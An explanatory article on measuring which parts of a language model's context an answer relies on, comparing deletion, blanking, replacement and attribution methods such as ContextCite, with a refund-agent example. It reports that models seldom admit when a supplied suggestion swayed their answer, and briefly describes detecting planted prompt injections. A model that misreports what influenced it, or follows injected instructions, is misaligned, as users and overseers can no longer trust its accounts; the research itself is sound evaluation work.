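# Removing versus substituting context when testing what a language model relies on

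## What it means for a model to rely on part of its context

A large language model's answer depends on what the model learned in training and on its context, the text it is given when it answers. In a simple chat, the context is little more than the user's messages. In a deployed assistant, it usually also includes a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant), documents retrieved by a search, outputs from tools such as a database lookup, and the model's own earlier turns. People who test these systems often need to know which part of the context an answer depends on, for instance whether an assistant refused a request because of an instruction or would have refused without it.

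Asking a model which parts of its context it relied on is unreliable. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) put a user's suggestion next to short factual questions, asked eleven leading models what their answers relied on, and checked each statement by rerunning the question without the suggestion. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models said they had relied on it in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. Evaluators therefore change part of the context and check whether the answer changes. Different ways of changing the context can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

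A customer asks a shop's support agent, built on a language model, for a refund on a pair of headphones. The system prompt contains a rule to apply the shop's published refund policy without exceptions. A search step has retrieved the policy page, which allows refunds within 30 days of the order, and a tool has looked up the order and found that it was placed 45 days ago. The agent refuses the refund, and an evaluator wants to know how much the refusal relies on the policy page. The page is the target text, the part of the context whose influence the evaluator is testing. The refusal may not depend on the page, because a 30-day limit is common in retail and a model trained on much of the web might assume one without it.

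### Reliance as a contrast

A language model has no single answer to a question. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system picks one, appends it and repeats. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, a method for tracing responses back to parts of the context, write the probability of a whole response $R$ with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, given a context $C$ and a query $Q$, as a product:

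$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

The same refund conversation, run many times, can therefore end in a refusal on most runs and in an offer of store credit on others. Reliance has to be a statement about that whole spread of answers. It is the distance between two distributions, one under the original context and one under a context $C'$ in which only the target text has changed:

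$$\text{reliance} = D\big(\,p(\cdot \mid Q, C),\; p(\cdot \mid Q, C')\,\big)$$

The number can't be interpreted until the evaluator specifies $C'$. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) makes this point about text classifiers. The rule for replacing words determines the counterfactual input, and a word is "important" only relative to that input. An evaluator has four main choices of $C'$ for the policy page.

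- Deletion: the page goes, and the context becomes shorter by its length.
- Blanking: the slot for the page stays, but holds only a placeholder such as "[document removed]".
- Matched replacement: another page from the same shop, equally long and about delivery times, takes its place.
- Counterfactual edit: the page stays as it was, except that the limit is now 60 days.

Suppose the agent refuses late refunds when it sees no policy, but follows whatever limit a policy page gives. Deleting the page would then show no reliance on it, while editing the limit would show a great deal. Both results are valid, because deletion tests what the agent does without a policy and editing tests what it does with a different one.

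In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models one-sentence documents of equal length and instructed them to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted their own knowledge. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document names Paris or describes snow melting on hills, but it answers "Tokyo" when the document names Tokyo. Replacing the true sentence with an irrelevant one therefore doesn't change the answer, while changing one word of it does. Between 92 and 100 per cent of runs followed the expected pattern, except when the smallest model received irrelevant documents, where refusals lowered the figure to 81 or 82 per cent.

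Reliance is a difference between arms (versions of the context, each sampled many times), so the rate from one arm can't measure it. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) took passages that a model had already cited for one sentence of its answer, planted four words from a different sentence in them, and counted how often the model cited the altered passages on a second run. It did so 79 to 90 per cent of the time across four datasets. Without the planted words the rate was 100 per cent, because the procedure had selected only passages that the model cited, so planting the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. Without that comparison, the high rate could be mistaken for evidence that the planted words strongly attracted citations.

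The effect of deleting a passage also depends on the rest of the context. Deleting the policy page might change a lot, but it might change nothing if the shop's system prompt repeated the 30-day limit. The result also applies only to the model tested. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, call such a score a property of the context-model pair.

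### Distances between answers

The simplest distance is a difference in rates. The evaluator picks a behaviour, such as refusing the refund, samples both arms many times and subtracts one rate from the other. This works on any model that returns text, and the result is easy to interpret. It requires a reliable way to classify answers, and it misses changes within a category, such as a refusal that becomes more hesitant. Some studies use the comparison to classify each answer individually. Zhou and colleagues, for example, drew one answer with the supplied information and four without it. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to and at most one of the four reruns gave the same answer. They counted it as non-influential if three or four reruns matched, and left the case unscored if two did.

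With access to token probabilities, an evaluator can instead keep the original response $R$ fixed and compute how much less likely it has become:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C', Q)$$

Measuring this log-probability drop requires no repeated sampling and can detect shifts too small to change any sampled answer. The drop reflects relative change, so a fall from 90 to 45 per cent and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent both give about 0.69, although customers would notice only the first. It is also tied to one exact wording, so a refusal counts as lost even if the model would still refuse in different words. Trinh and colleagues prefer to score whether the answer is still correct, partly because likelihood-based measures tend to be biased towards attribution methods built on the same kind of calculation.

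The third common choice, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole distribution. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use it to define the "persuasion score" of a context $c$ for a question $q$:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid c, q)\,\log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

The score is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and a score of zero means that the context did not change the distribution over answers $a$. The baseline is the question without the context, so the score is a deletion test.

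KL divergence measures how much a context changes a model's answer probabilities, but not which answer the context favours. If a model is evenly split between two answers, a context that raises the first to 90 per cent gets the same score, 0.37 nats, as one that raises the second to 90 per cent. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) address this with a score that measures movement towards a chosen answer. In its simplest form, the score is the probability of that answer with the context minus its probability without it, so it ranges from −1 to 1. They tested it on 500 questions about official languages, each with a context that contradicted the truth. Some contexts substantially raised the probability of the suggested language without making it the model's top answer, an effect that comparing only top answers would miss.

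The sum in the KL formula runs over every possible answer, so no one can compute it. Du and colleagues approximated it using only the distribution over the next token. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) objects that a first token does not represent a whole answer, and instead averages the divergence over pairs of sampled answers. In the refund case, "I'm sorry" and "I'm happy to help" begin the same way, so a measure based only on the first token could miss the difference between refusing the refund and paying it.

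### Necessity, sufficiency and support

A target text is necessary for an answer if the answer would be different without it, and sufficient if it produces the answer without the other material. The two notions have a long history in the philosophy of causation, which *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) traces through J. L. Mackie and David Lewis. Trinh and colleagues turn them into measurements. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on a set of questions in four conditions: with the full context, with no context, with selected passages removed, and with only those passages kept. Then

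$$\text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

Each is a share of the accuracy that the full context adds.

The gain that passages produce on their own can differ from the gain lost when they are removed. Trinh and colleagues built contexts from six source passages for multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and used several methods to rank the passages by importance. On Qwen3-32B, the top three passages from the best-performing method recovered the whole gain from the context on their own, yet removing them eliminated only 44 per cent of it, probably because the remaining passages held much of the same information. On a smaller model, LLaMA3-8B, the top passage alone recovered half of the gain, but removing it eliminated three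 quarters, so part of its contribution depended on the other passages.

Testing one part at a time can miss redundant parts. If two documents each suffice for an answer, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both look irrelevant until the evaluator removes them together. In the refund example, by contrast, the policy page may well be necessary, but it is not sufficient because it cannot justify the refusal without the order date. Necessity and sufficiency also depend on what replaces the missing parts. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both only relative to a reference distribution, which supplies the replacements.

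What the model learned in training can make a passage redundant, just as another document can. A low score can therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its content. To separate these explanations, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the source material and ran the attribution methods again. Although the passages were unchanged, three of the four methods gave lower scores, and the rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed only moderately (0.34 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement).

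A text can also affect the model's computation without changing the answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state whether an answer came from memory or from the context. When either source would have been enough, the estimate was "context" in 87.1 per cent of cases. A deletion test on such questions would often find no reliance, because the model could still answer from memory. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "non-influential" in their sense means only that there was no measured change in the answer, which does not rule out internal use. Measuring reliance as a distance between answer distributions has the same limit.

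A source can support a model's statement even if the model did not rely on it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative if it supports a statement, regardless of which model made it, and contributive if it helped cause the model to make the statement. They defined contributive sources in terms of training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to context. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing the same fact. The citation is correct either way, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from the document. If the model already had the answer and then searched for a document that agreed, the citation is a rationalisation after the fact.

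Khan and Bhuyan measured how easily a model's citation can be moved away from the evidence. Their baseline model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they appended four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the context. When the altered passage was one not previously cited for the claim, the model switched its citation in this way for 52 of 371 claims from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

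An auditor who reads the policy page and the order date will find that they fully support the agent's refusal to give a refund, so the decision was defensible. But before the shop changes the page, it needs to know whether the agent would have decided otherwise under a more generous policy, and the audit doesn't show that.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Every test of this kind alters the model's context, and the result is easier to interpret if the altered context is in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the model's training data. An input is out-of-distribution if it is so unlike the training data that training did not shape the model's response to it.

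Hase and colleagues illustrate the second case with a classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To test how much a word matters, an evaluator replaces it with a special mask token. That token never appeared in the training examples, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights and the training settings. The word's estimated importance therefore depends on those factors too.

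For a small classifier with a known dataset, it is reasonably clear which inputs are out-of-distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) creates such a case for language models by using TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4. If a model is trained from scratch on these stories alone, its training data should contain essentially no typing errors, so a story with misspelt words is out-of-distribution for it. The same story would not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web.

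General-purpose models are trained on so much text that *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs as blurry. *LMD3* (2024) counts a text as in-distribution only if it comes directly from the training corpus, which makes all 14,042 questions of MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, out-of-distribution. This strict definition is of little use here because nearly every new message to the refund agent would also be out-of-distribution. Looser definitions depend on how closely a text resembles the training data, which is impossible to judge without knowing that data. Developers usually disclose only basic facts about it, such as the cutoff date, the number of tokens and the main sources, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024)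 notes that outsiders often cannot even rule out that a test item was in the training data, which makes it hard to define a shift away from that data.

This makes the four changes to the policy page hard to rank by eye. A support conversation with no policy page could be ordinary, or it could be odd because the system prompt refers to a policy that is missing. People do write "[document removed]", but only the model's developer could check whether the training data ever had that phrase in the slot for a search result. Even the edited page, which looks the most natural of the four, could conflict with other text in the context.

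For some open models, it is possible to partly check whether a text resembles the training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) counted how often six-token sequences from its test statements occur in the open corpus used for the OLMo 2 models. The counts correlated strongly with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, which supports using perplexity as a substitute when the corpus is closed. Perplexity is a better guide for ordinary sentences than for blanked text, because a long run of identical placeholder tokens becomes easy to predict after the first few. Such a run can have low perplexity even if nothing like it occurred in training.

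## Deleting the text

Deletion is the simplest of the four changes. If the context has several parts, the evaluator can delete each one in turn, restoring it before deleting the next. This procedure is known as leave-one-out. Let $N$ be the set of all parts and $P(S)$ the probability of the original answer when the context contains only the parts in $S$. The leave-one-out score of part $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i = P(N) - P(N \setminus \{i\})$$

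The refund agent's context has three main parts (the rule, the policy page and the order record), so leave-one-out needs three extra arms. Dividing the context into smaller parts requires more passes through the model, because each part is removed separately. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues split the contexts of standard datasets into sentences, the Wikipedia articles in one dataset averaged 166 sentences and the longest had 872.

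### ContextCite: deleting many parts at once

ContextCite reduces this cost by deleting about half of the context at a time, at random, and then estimating which parts made the difference.

1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and keep the response $R$ that the model gave with the full context.
2. Draw a random list $v$ of $d$ zeros and ones, and delete every source that has a zero. Each source has an even chance of staying.
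3. Compute $f(v)$, the probability of exactly the response $R$ given the shortened context. The model writes nothing new in this step and only scores the old response.
4. Convert this probability to a logit, $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a linear model, while logits have no limits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $n$ random deletions, then fit a linear model to the results with LASSO, a regression method that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero:

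$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j) - b - w \cdot v_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

6. Read the weight $w_i$ as the score of source $i$. It estimates how much the logit rises when that source is present.

In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 to determine 98 weights and a constant. LASSO needs fewer because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the number of deletions required grows mainly with the number of those sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, which is consistent with a linear model.

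Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate such scores in two ways. The top-$k$ log-probability drop applies the earlier log-probability drop to $C_{-k}$, the context without the $k$ highest-scoring sources:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k}, Q)$$

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether the scores predict the effects of new random deletions $v_1, \dots, v_m$. For each one, it adds up the scores of the sources that remain and compares these sums with the actual probabilities:

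$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\; \{w \cdot v_1, \dots, w \cdot v_m\}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, so an LDS of 1 means the scores rank all the new deletions correctly.

On three datasets and two small open models, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. But both metrics in this comparison delete text, as ContextCite does, so a good result shows that the scores predict the effects of deletion but leaves open whether deletion was the right test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that removing the text was a design choice and that they could have used a placeholder instead.

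Deletion works well for finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, because usually no other passage repeats the instruction and the model can't have learned it in training. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source in more than 95 per cent of cases, although some of the test sets had only about twenty examples. In one miss, researchers had planted a string of characters in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make a model refuse to summarise it. ContextCite attributed the refusal mainly to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, and the model refused even without the planted string.

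### The removal test in CREDIT

Zhou and colleagues use their comparison of one answer with four reruns to train models as well as to check them. Their method, CREDIT (October 2026), teaches a model to name a piece of supplied information only if its answer depended on it. Let $a_s$ be the answer that the text points to, $a$ the model's answer with the text present, and $c$ the number of reruns without it that match $a_s$. The label is

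$$\text{influence} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_s \text{ and } c \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } a \ne a_s \text{ or } c \ge 3 \\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under the second line, a text counts as non-influential whenever the final answer differs from the one it supports, even if the text changed the answer, for example by prompting the model to correct a mistake. The same applies if the text only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, so the label measures dependence, not internal reliance.

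The labels appear fairly stable, even with only four reruns. In a check with eight answers per arm, the share of answers matching the suggestion rose by 82 percentage points on questions labelled "influential" and by 7 to 9 points on the others. When the team simulated new draws of the four reruns, 97 to 98 per cent of the labels stayed the same. Some errors came from deciding whether two answers match. In one case the model answered "rain" in three of the four reruns and "raindrops" in the other. The judge treated these as different answers, so the suggestion "raindrops" looked influential.

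The table shows six of the eleven frontier models Zhou and colleagues checked, including the two that named influential suggestions in more than 31 per cent of cases. Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on.

| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not | Influential cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 282 |
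| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 270 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 396 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 207 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 126 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 184 |

GPT-5 mini's high rate is weak evidence that it discloses influence, because it named the suggestion almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference. When the models' final line named nothing, the rest of the response acknowledged an influential suggestion in at most 3 per cent of cases. Wrong suggestions swayed these models on only 0.6 to 5.9 per cent of trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8 per cent of questions about common misconceptions.

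The test takes four extra answers for one piece of information and eight for two, and pieces that matter only in combination need additional test conditions. The evaluator must also be able to remove the text without changing the task. According to Zhou and colleagues, this is easy for a user's suggestion but not for a system prompt, the conversation history or a tool output in the middle of an agent's work.

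### Redundant passages

Suppose the policy page and a help-centre article both state the 30-day limit. The agent refuses the refund with probability 0.95 when both are in the context, 0.94 when only one is, and 0.10 when neither is. Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, although together they raise the probability by 0.85.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids this problem. It adds the parts one by one, records how much each raises the probability when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. For $d$ parts,

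$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[P(S \cup \{i\}) - P(S)\big]$$

Two passages can be added in only two orders. Whichever comes first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.94, a gain of 0.84, and the other adds 0.01. Each passage's average gain is therefore (0.84 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.425, and the two averages add up to the full gain of 0.85.

An exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it needs the probability for every subset of the parts, which means 1,024 subsets for ten documents and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for 98 sentences. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes it as feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) notes that random sampling can approximate the values, but each sampled subset still requires a computationally intensive run.

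The 0.01 figure predicts what will happen if the shop takes down the policy page and leaves the article up. The 0.85 figure, from deleting both passages, measures how much the refusal depends on seeing the 30-day limit. The Shapley value of 0.425 shares credit between the passages. It doesn't correspond to any single deletion, and removing one page would not lower refusals by 42 points.

ContextCite also splits the credit between the two passages. An ordinary linear fit to the four logits in this example gives each passage a weight of 2.57. But the fitted model predicts a refusal probability of 0.27 with neither passage, instead of the true 0.10, because a linear model can't capture that either passage adds almost nothing when the other is present. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to struggle when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on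 deletions not used for the fit. More copies make the problem worse. If five sentences state the limit, a random deletion removes all five only one time in 32, so a run of 32 deletions would include one such case on average.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score a part of the context only by the information it provides about the output that the rest of the context does not. They worry that crediting every copy of a duplicated part falsely suggests that several independent sources agree. In their example, two people give the same directions to a café, and the second adds nothing. They suggest that the first person should get most of the credit, but under their formula exact duplicates both score zero. This is a serious drawback for a safety evaluation, since an attacker's instruction that appears twice in the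 context would score zero.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines how often redundancy matters in questions about long documents, such as financial reports and research papers. In about a fifth of the questions in the main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location the benchmark marked as evidence. The share was 54 per cent for financial reports and 4 per cent for tutorial slides.

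Yuan and colleagues then gave four models six-page inputs that included a copy of the evidence. They covered the evidence with grey boxes or, for a text-only model, replaced it with a placeholder. This is blanking, but redundancy affects it in the same way as deletion. Hiding only the marked evidence left 76 to 94 per cent of previously correct answers correct, while hiding every known copy as well left 20 to 53 per cent correct. Testing the marked location alone therefore missed that the answer depended on the fact for 41 to 56 per cent of the correct answers. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), but hiding an equal area of random text had a much smaller effect (4 to 10 per cent). Even hiding all the copies doesn't reveal which one the model read.

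An evaluator can therefore look for other copies before deleting anything, although a simple text search is imprecise. When Yuan and colleagues searched for pages containing the same key words or numbers, they found 88 per cent of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the pages they flagged contained a copy. A search for "30 days" in the shop's documents could just as easily find a delivery time.

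The model's own response can also contain a copy of the deleted information. ContextCite can score one sentence of a response while keeping the earlier sentences fixed. If a response says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", deleting the source of the birth year may not make the second sentence any less likely, because the year is still in the first. Similarly, an agent's refusal could appear independent of the policy page if its response had already quoted the 30-day limit. Regenerating the whole response avoids this.

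### Knowledge from training

A passage tends to score lower once a model has learned its content, but Trinh and colleagues found that low scores did not reliably identify what a model had learned. They built contexts from three passages that came from their fine-tuning data and three that did not, then used scores from four attribution methods to tell which were which. The best result was 52 per cent correct, where chance would give 50. The methods were not designed for this task, so the team added its own sorting rules. Changing the cut-off between high and low scores did not help on the two models where they tried it.

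The usual metrics don't reveal the problem, because a method can predict the effects of deletion very well and still give a low score to a passage that contains the answer. In tests by Trinh and colleagues with LLaMA3-8B, ContextCite had an almost perfect LDS of 0.97 on questions about Wikipedia articles. On the cybersecurity questions, the agreement between its rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.42.

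One partial remedy is to work out in advance which deletions should matter. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, did this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and asks the solver to translate others. Their Question Damage Score counts how many questions lose a word they need when one example is deleted. Let $T_r$ be the words from the examples that also appear in question $r$ or its official answer, and let $n(t)$ be the number of examples that contain word $t$. The score of example $j$ is

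$$D_Q(j) = \big|\{\, r : \text{some } t \in T_r \text{ appears in example } j \text{ and } n(t) = 1 \,\}\big|$$

In a puzzle about Pali, only the third example contains the word *hoti* ("is"). Two questions require that word, so the example is load-bearing and its score is 2. In a puzzle about Abawiri, the third example is redundant because the other examples contain the same words and grammar. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was load-bearing.

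The score doesn't depend on any model, which makes an unchanged answer easier to interpret. If the deleted example was redundant, the answer is expected to stay the same. If the example was needed to answer a question, a correct answer to that question suggests that the model remembered the puzzle, inferred the missing word from other clues or guessed.

Majmudar and Filatova made two altered versions of each of 53 puzzles, one by deleting a random example and the other by deleting the example with the highest score. They told three frontier models to answer "N/A" if they lacked the information. Across the 106 altered puzzles, deleting an example never made GPT-5.4 switch from answering to abstaining, but it made Gemini 3 Flash switch twice and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switch 21 times. For 21 of the 53 original puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on an altered version that it had separately judged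 unsolvable as it did on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90.

This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it may seem. A puzzle's score averages over all its questions, including those the deletion didn't affect, and a model that had already failed the affected question couldn't lose points on it. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of the improvements may be chance. The damage score treats words as indivisible, so it can count a word as lost even when its parts appear in other examples. It is clearer that the models rarely reported that information was missing, so an evaluator who deletes the refund policy can't assume that the agent will point out the gap.

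### What else a deletion changes

Redundancy and prior knowledge can make a deleted text seem less important than it is. Deletion can also make a text seem too important, because it changes more than the information available to the model.

Removing a text shortens the context, which might itself affect performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), two models performed at least 7.9 per cent worse when 30,000 tokens separated the evidence from the question, even though a mask prevented the models from attending to those tokens. Later experiments suggest that the mask caused much of this drop. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that 32,000 tokens of neutral filler did not reduce accuracy when a model could attend to them, while masking the same filler reduced accuracy by 46 percentage points. Shortening the refund agent's context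 by one page would probably have little effect through length alone.

Text that is irrelevant to the question can still affect a model's answer through its content. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant passages made the correct answer less likely. The effect reached its full size at about 50 tokens and remained when the passage came after the question, so it seems to depend more on content than on length or position. Deleting an irrelevant page could therefore change the answer by removing a distraction. Similarly, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a model gave better answers on two question-answering datasets when they kept only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest. If deleting text changes the answer, that shows the text affected the answer, but not that the model used it as evidence.

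Deletion also moves the remaining text. Models can use information differently depending on whether it is at the beginning, middle or end of their input. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) finds that this pattern changes as the input fills the context window, the maximum length a model can process. Removing a long document from a nearly full window could therefore change how the model uses the rest of the text. This matters less when removing a one-page policy from a short conversation.

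Finally, the remaining text may refer to something that was deleted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence removes the fact about Charlie, but it also changes the meaning of the third, because "he" now refers to John. Likewise, the refund agent's system prompt still refers to the missing policy, so the agent might refuse because it has no policy to apply rather than because the order is too old. Deleting the system prompt as well may not leave the agent without one, since some chat software then inserts a default prompt.

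The evaluator also has to decide where the target text ends. In a dataset with several documents per question, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept a document's title if any of the document's sentences remained, and otherwise removed it. If the evaluator deletes the policy page but leaves its heading, the agent sees an empty search result, and the test becomes a form of blanking.

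## Blanking the text: placeholders, whitespace and attention masks

Blanking removes the content of the target text but keeps its place, so later text, such as the order record in the refund example, can keep its position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), which tests methods for ranking tokens by importance, hides tokens instead of deleting them because deletion would move the remaining tokens and require tokenizing the text again. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related reason for using a stand-in, which is that deletion can make the input less like the training data. But a stand-in can also be unfamiliar to the model, sometimes more so than text with the passage missing.

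### What each form changes

A language model converts every token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and keeps track of the token's position. In each layer, a token then collects information from itself and the tokens before it through attention. The share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} m_k\, e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score the model computes for tokens $i$ and $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if token $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The common forms of blanking change different parts of this calculation.

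- A written placeholder, such as "[document removed]", consists of ordinary tokens with their own embeddings and scores. It also tells the model something, and an agent might respond by apologising that the policy is unavailable. One placeholder is much shorter than a page, so the later text moves forward unless the evaluator repeats it.
- Whitespace, dots or padding tokens can fill the whole length of the page. They have little meaning, but they still receive a share of the attention. The evaluator has to count tokens, not characters, because a tokenizer may merge several spaces into one token.
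- Mask tokens and unknown tokens are special vocabulary items. The evaluator puts one in place of each token on the page.
- A zero vector replaces the embedding of each token with a list of zeros. The positions stay the same, but the model receives an embedding that ordinary text doesn't produce.
- An attention mask sets $m_j$ to 0 for every token on the page. The text and its positions stay the same, but later tokens can't collect any information from the page.

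Zero vectors and attention masks require access to the model's internals. An evaluator who can only send text to a commercial model has to use placeholders or whitespace.

Attention shares always add up to 1, so hiding one text increases the shares of the others. Suppose that, in one part of the model, the last token before the agent's reply gives 30 per cent of its attention to the policy page, 20 per cent to the rule and 50 per cent to the order record. If the evaluator hides the page and the attention scores for the other two texts stay the same, the rule gets 29 per cent and the order record gets 71 per cent. A placeholder would receive some of that attention.

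The mask has to hide the page from all later tokens, not just from the reply. The order record comes after the page, so its tokens normally contain information from the page. If the evaluator hides the page only from the reply, that information can still reach the reply through the order record.

Masking a whole passage from attention differs from deleting it only in the gap that masking leaves in the position numbers. In one experiment, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* implements masking by deleting the tokens and increasing the position numbers of the later text by the number of tokens deleted. A check on a Llama model confirmed that this matched explicit masking.

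Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on Wikipedia text and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They then deleted or masked function words, such as "the" and "in", in the test sentences. Deleting the words generally reduced accuracy more than masking them, which suggests that the models benefited from information about where the words had been. However, the masking results varied between training runs.

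### The 2021 comparison of replacement methods

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input of a text classifier. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that learn by filling in masked words, on each of two tasks. The tasks were judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2) and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens and measured the loss of accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so they attributed differences in accuracy to how unnatural the resulting inputs were.

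Attention masks and mask tokens reduced performance the least. On SNLI, the better of the two outperformed the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Zero vectors lowered performance by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than attention masks did. Hase and colleagues therefore recommended attention masks or mask tokens for models that have not been further trained on incomplete inputs.

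The remaining method, marginalisation, was often more than 10 points worse than the best one. It uses a second model to propose plausible words for the gaps, and averages the classifier's predictions over the completed texts $\tilde{x}$, giving more weight to the more plausible ones:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{\tilde{x}} p(y \mid \tilde{x})\, p(\tilde{x} \mid x_{\text{kept}})$$

The method that fills the gaps with plausible words had the lowest accuracy, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its sentences were unnatural, because a plausible replacement can change the right label. Suppose the original text is "a dull film" and the test removes "dull". Plausible replacements include "good" and "great", and the classifier would be right to call the new text positive. This would still count as an error, because the original label is negative.

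Accuracy can also stay high on a very unnatural input if the remaining words still identify the label. The comparison is more informative about the four methods that add no new content. It doesn't show that plausible text is further from the training data than a row of mask tokens.

The good result for mask tokens may not apply to current chat models, most of which learn by predicting the next token rather than filling in masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the baseline for its own model, which saw masks throughout training. It contrasts this with next-token models, which never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information. Even so, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with a mask token and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution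 artefacts.

### How often Gemma found the altered text improbable

An experiment on Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, gives reason to doubt that description. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested the standard instruction-tuned version, which follows requests in ordinary language, and a version they had fine-tuned to classify the kinds of text used in the test.

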